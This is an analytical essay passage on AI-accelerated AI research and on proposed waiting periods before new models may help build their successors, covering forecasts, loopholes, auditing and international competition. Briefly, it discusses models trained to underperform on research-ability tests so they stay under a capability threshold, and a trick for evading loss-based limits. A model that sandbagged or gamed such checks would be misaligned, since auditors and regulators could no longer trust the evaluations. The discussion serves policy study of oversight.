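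The company might not catch up completely, because its researchers have to work with the old model during the long interval. This barely slows progress if AI contributes little to the research, as in OpenAI's case before 2026, but it slows progress a great deal if AI does most of the research, because better models would have found things that the old one missed. That is also why the 90-day delay in the table mattered most when $k$ was high.

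gw's dates also show how the generation interval and the loop delay can come apart. By gw's guess, only five or six months passed between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Since the largest runs take three to four months, OpenAI could fit several steps into that time only if the runs overlapped. A run that starts before the previous one ends can use its early results, but not the finished model.

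### Experiments that have to wait for each other

Before researchers can train the final model of a generation, they have to find out what to train, and some of their experiments depend on the results of others. Suppose a new method needs four successive rounds of tests, and each takes five days because a small model has to train that long before the differences show. The method will take at least 20 days to develop, however many researchers work on it. If better algorithms cut the final training run from 90 days to 9, these 20 days would become the larger part of the delay and limit the overall speedup, as the human share of the work does in Amdahl's law.

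Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) that more researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the research into different tasks and combine the results. Twice as many workers and machines can always make twice as many robots by doing the same thing twice, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have made only one discovery.

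The usual models of an intelligence explosion don't include this limit. They allow for diminishing returns, so that doubling the number of researchers might speed up progress by only 50%, but they assume that every further doubling speeds it up by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of trying out changes and learning from the results.

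Trammell therefore adds what he calls "parallelization technology", which is anything that lets more research go on usefully at once. It could be a simulator that tests many factory layouts at the same time, or software that coordinates a team of AI agents. In simplified form, if $N$ is the amount of research labour available and $P$ is the amount that current technology can use at once, the amount that counts is

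$$R = \min(N, P)$$

With a million AI researchers and a $P$ of ten thousand, another million would add nothing.

Suppose AI does all the research and $N$ grows explosively as algorithms improve. If $P$ keeps up with $N$, the explosion goes ahead as in the usual models. If $P$ grows more slowly than $N$ but still faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower. If $P$ grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

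The last case is close to the speed limit on self-improvement that Zarncke's question suggested. But this limit would apply even if training took no time, so the interval between model generations doesn't set it.

Economists often infer that the feedback will be strong enough for an explosion because algorithms have improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. Trammell accepts that this is necessary, but it was measured when researchers were scarce, so we can't infer from it what happens when they are plentiful and something else is scarce.

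AIs doing research should be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and results without years of education. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in $P$. But identical researchers tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, staff had to pass the best ideas between groups of agents, which suggests that the agents weren't combining their work well enough by themselves.

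Some improvements get around the limit. An AI that chooses better experiments needs fewer rounds to reach the same result, and faster chips shorten each round. Pachocki notes that deep learning relies on experiments more than mathematics does, but also that researchers have missed simple insights for years. Such an insight could replace a long series of tests, and a much better model might find it quickly.

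Nobody has measured $P$ for AI research. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress within a year, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, to larger and larger groups of agents for the same length of time to see when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

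In a related test on the NanoGPT speedrun, METR gave models more money instead of more agents. According to The Decoder, six models could each spend up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively. Human contributors had needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1%. METR estimated that even the best model was cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300.

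So these models reached diminishing returns quickly, at least on a problem that people had already improved 78 times. The test doesn't show whether more agents would have got in each other's way or whether the easy ideas were gone, and Trammell's experiment would have to distinguish the two. The test also used models from before the autumn of 2026. Most of the money spent on the human work had gone into ideas that failed, and a model that could recognise such ideas without testing them would save the money and days spent on the tests.

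## Mandatory waits before a new model may help build the next

If each new model speeds up work on the next, a government could slow the process by making new models wait before they help build others. Dario Amodei proposed such a rule on 30 November 2026. The rule applies the argument behind Zarncke's question, that improvement can go no faster than new models come into use. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote Amodei comparing the rule to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away.

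### The proposal and the trial

The law that Amodei outlines would also require risk assessments, outside tests, and evaluators who work inside the companies, but the waiting period is the part aimed directly at the feedback loop. It is where Amodei wants to draw the line on the spectrum of recursive self-improvement. In the passage that Lifland quotes, companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. An agency could then lengthen the wait substantially.

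As worded, the rule restricts only research on capabilities. During the wait, a company could still test the model, sell it to customers or use it for safety research.

Anthropic is trying a shorter wait on itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* explains that work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that Amodei argues even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately.

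Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and safeguards. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. In the meantime, its staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Unlike the 14-day wait, which keeps a finished model out of capability research, this delay makes the new model arrive later.

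The idea is older than Amodei's essay. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggested a much stricter version in *How to pace the US frontier*. Under this version, AI companies would have to wait perhaps nine months after a model finished training before using it in AI research.

### How much time a wait buys

The AI Futures Project has used its model of AI progress to forecast the effects of Amodei's proposals, and Gould and Bostock ran the same model for a later milestone, superintelligence. The table gives the delay to each milestone. Lifland reports the medians in the first two delay columns, and the last column is from Gould and Bostock.

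| Wait for each new model | AI fully automates AI research | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The forecasts for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous, and a rule that let small improvements through would cause less delay. The medians come from very wide distributions. Gould and Bostock's results fit Lifland's well, but both come from the same forecasting model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

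The delays are modest because research continues with the best model whose wait is over. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 30 days, and each one makes research 20% faster than the one before. Under a 60-day wait, its researchers are always two models behind, so they work at $1/1.2^2$, or about 69%, of the speed they would have with the newest model. They lose about 18 days of progress in every 60, or roughly 110 days over a year. That is more than the length of the wait but far less than if research stopped for 60 days after every model.

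If each model instead made research twice as fast as the one before, the researchers would work at a quarter of the possible speed and lose 45 days in every 60. Both examples overstate the loss, because slower research also delays the next models or makes them less impressive, so the permitted model is not quite so far behind. But they show why a wait has more effect when models are improving quickly. The AI Futures Project counts this as a political advantage, because people who doubt rapid self-improvement would expect the rule to barely slow anything down and so have little reason to oppose it.

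The later milestones slip by more because an old model is a greater handicap once AI does most of the research.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic's 14 days are absurdly few. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that Anthropic is six generations away from losing control of its AI, and that all progress stops during each wait. The waits would then delay that loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström meant these assumptions to favour Anthropic, and the forecasts suggest that they do. Research does not stop during the wait, and Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half of Häggström's.

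Lifland is more positive about the trial, calling its effect "non-negligible" and the practice useful, but also wants a longer wait. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock point out that a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. In their results, lengthening the wait from 14 to 60 days adds 89 days of delay, or a little under two days for each extra day of waiting. If that ratio held for longer waits, a one-year delay would need a wait of about six months.

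### Why postponing a training run does so little

The AI Futures Project's model predicts that Anthropic's six-week postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, even though the postponement is three times as long as the 14-day wait. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

This is because, as with any longer interval between generations, research continues with the existing models, and the run that starts in January can include what Anthropic's researchers learned in the extra six weeks. They lose only the new model's help during that time.

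The comparison with the waiting period is not quite fair, because Anthropic postponed only one run, while the forecast applies the 14-day wait to every new model throughout the period of rapid progress. Postponing every run by six weeks would delay progress by more than two or three days. Even so, the small figure fits the earlier conclusion that the time between training runs is a poor measure of how slow the feedback is.

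A waiting period of fixed length can leave the generation interval unchanged. Suppose a company finishes models on 1 January, 1 February and 1 March 2027. With a 60-day wait, it starts using them in its research on 2 March, 2 April and 30 April. The gaps are still 31 and 28 days, but each model is 60 days older when the company starts using it. The wait therefore lengthens the loop delay, the same quantity that held back growth in the delay equation.

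So the most important interval for this policy is between having a better model and using it in research. Zarncke asked about the succession of generations, but a company could produce generations very often and still improve slowly if each one had to wait a long time before being used in research.

### What counts as a new model

A rule that requires a wait for each new model has to define "new model," which raises the same problem as defining "generation." Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. If a company updates its model every week, and each update is too small to count, a year of updates could add up to a whole generation that never had to wait. Cursor already produces new versions of Composer as often as every five hours. A regulator could close this gap by comparing each version with the best one that has already completed its wait, instead of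 with last week's version.

The waiting period also needs a defined start. One reader of the AI Futures Project's nine-month proposal objected that it would be quite difficult to say when training ends. If every update restarts the wait, the company can still use a frozen copy of the weights from 60 days ago, as intended. If updates don't restart it, the company could declare an early version finished, keep training it for two months, and have a much better model ready to use the day the wait ends.

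The AI Futures Project mentions an alternative that needs no dates, which is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it scores below a certain level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A company might then train its models to do badly on purpose on tests of research ability. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this by fine-tuning the model on research tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and by having AI auditors search the company's work for signs of such training.

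As Amodei worded it, the proposal also restricts only models, not their scaffolds. During a new model's waiting period, the company's permitted model can keep rewriting the software around itself, and AIDE² improved considerably in eight days that way. The waiting period therefore slows self-improvement that requires new weights, but not the faster loops that change only the software around existing weights.

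A company could also get around the rule through its customers. If it may sell a model that its own researchers may not yet use, an outside firm could use the model to generate training data and sell that data back to the company. The company could also train on records of its customers' use. The AI Futures Project discusses both problems under a different rule and suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data. A waiting period would presumably need similar terms.

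Keeping the model from customers as well would block these paths, but it would strengthen another objection from the same reader, that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models behave well. The AI Futures Project counts early public release among the rule's benefits. Companies now tend to use their best models internally first. Under a long wait, the public would get them before the company's own researchers did, which would give society more time to react. That benefit would disappear if companies held back release too, and Anthropic has recently paused the general release of its new frontier models.

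### Who could check

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic is keeping its promises. Tech Trenches points out that they never saw the original November date for the training run and won't see the day it starts. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October provides some evidence for the postponement, because it already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The 14-day wait is harder to check, because people comply by not using a model for one kind of work while they use it freely for others.

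An auditor would therefore have to examine the model's work and decide whether it counts as capabilities research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some trial and error. The exemption for safety research makes it harder. When Anthropic's Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, they were working on AI safety, but a method that trains strong models well under weak supervision could also make those models more useful. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities.

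The group suggests dropping the exemption if companies abuse it. It also suggests requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But if companies had to publish too much, they might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and would then learn less about the models they actually use.

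Auditors also need access that a company can't withdraw when the findings become inconvenient. Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily. Readers of the AI Futures Project's proposal contrasted this with banking, where the law gives examiners a right to enter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports embedded evaluators but thinks companies are already giving them less than the promised employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei's proposal would legally require such access, without which the waiting period would depend largely on trust.

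### Other companies

A company that waits alone gives its rivals an advantage, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains. Each week it waits, they can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors. Häggström notes that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same, and finds this indefensible. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

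Companies could agree on a wait among themselves, but American antitrust law makes this risky. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. Existing legal protections for joint research cover only part of this risk. A law that imposed the same wait on everyone would avoid both the antitrust risk and the disadvantage of being the first to wait.

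A mandatory wait might take too long to enact. A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal estimated that it would take four to six years to pass a statute, set up an agency and write enforceable regulations. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days. The forecasts above assume the rule begins in January 2027, so each month of delay in starting it would reduce what it could achieve.

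### China

An American law would not bind Chinese companies, and Amodei accepts that this limits how far democracies can slow down. Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, quotes Amodei's statement in his September essay that Chinese projects will pull ahead if the United States slows down by more than its lead.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are about six to seven months behind American ones. They would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work, for instance by training on the outputs of American models or copying methods that already work. Slower American progress would therefore slow Chinese progress too, and ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on American AI research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. A 60-to-90-day wait is forecast to cause delays of up to five months, which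 is also shorter than the current lead.

This reassurance depends on whether companies release new models during the wait. If an American company sells a model that its own researchers may not yet use, Chinese companies that get access to it could learn from it first, or even use it in their own research. Delaying public release as well would remove that advantage, but Amodei's waiting period does not require that delay.

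A nine-month wait would be much riskier. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. At a little under two days of delay for each day of waiting, a nine-month wait would delay superintelligence by almost a year and a half. But that ratio comes from two much shorter waits and may not hold for nine months, and China would have less to copy in the meantime. The AI Futures Project responds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it.

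In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead would make the US comfortable slowing down. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and American policy seems to imply that a larger lead is always better. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the lead allows, and therefore wants a pause in AI research followed by an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

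### Limits on computation and on pre-training

Limiting computing power slows the loop without a mandatory wait. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on published safety research, which would leave about 5% for making models more capable. Companies could then run fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers, and their training runs would take longer.

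A limit on computation would have an effect from the first day, even if people still did all the research. A waiting period has little effect until AI contributes a lot, after which its effect grows. In the AI Futures Project's model, the nine-month wait allows faster progress than the limits on computation at lower levels of ability, and slower progress at higher ones. That counts in favour of waiting, because the group thinks extra time is most valuable late in the process, when the risks are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research.

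Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, which companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. A limit on loss alone would restrict pre-training but not post-training, scaffolds or the use of new models in research. Companies could also evade it. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable and still comply with any limit on loss, because giving zero probability to every token with a Z in it would make its loss on ordinary text infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but might miss subtler ones.

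Larsen and colleagues point out that all these limits let unused progress build up. The form of that progress affects how quickly a company could catch up. Under a limit on loss, the company accumulates better methods, which it would still have to use in a training run, whereas under a waiting period it accumulates finished models. If a government ended a 90-day wait, or a company ignored it, the company's researchers could immediately start using a model up to three months newer.
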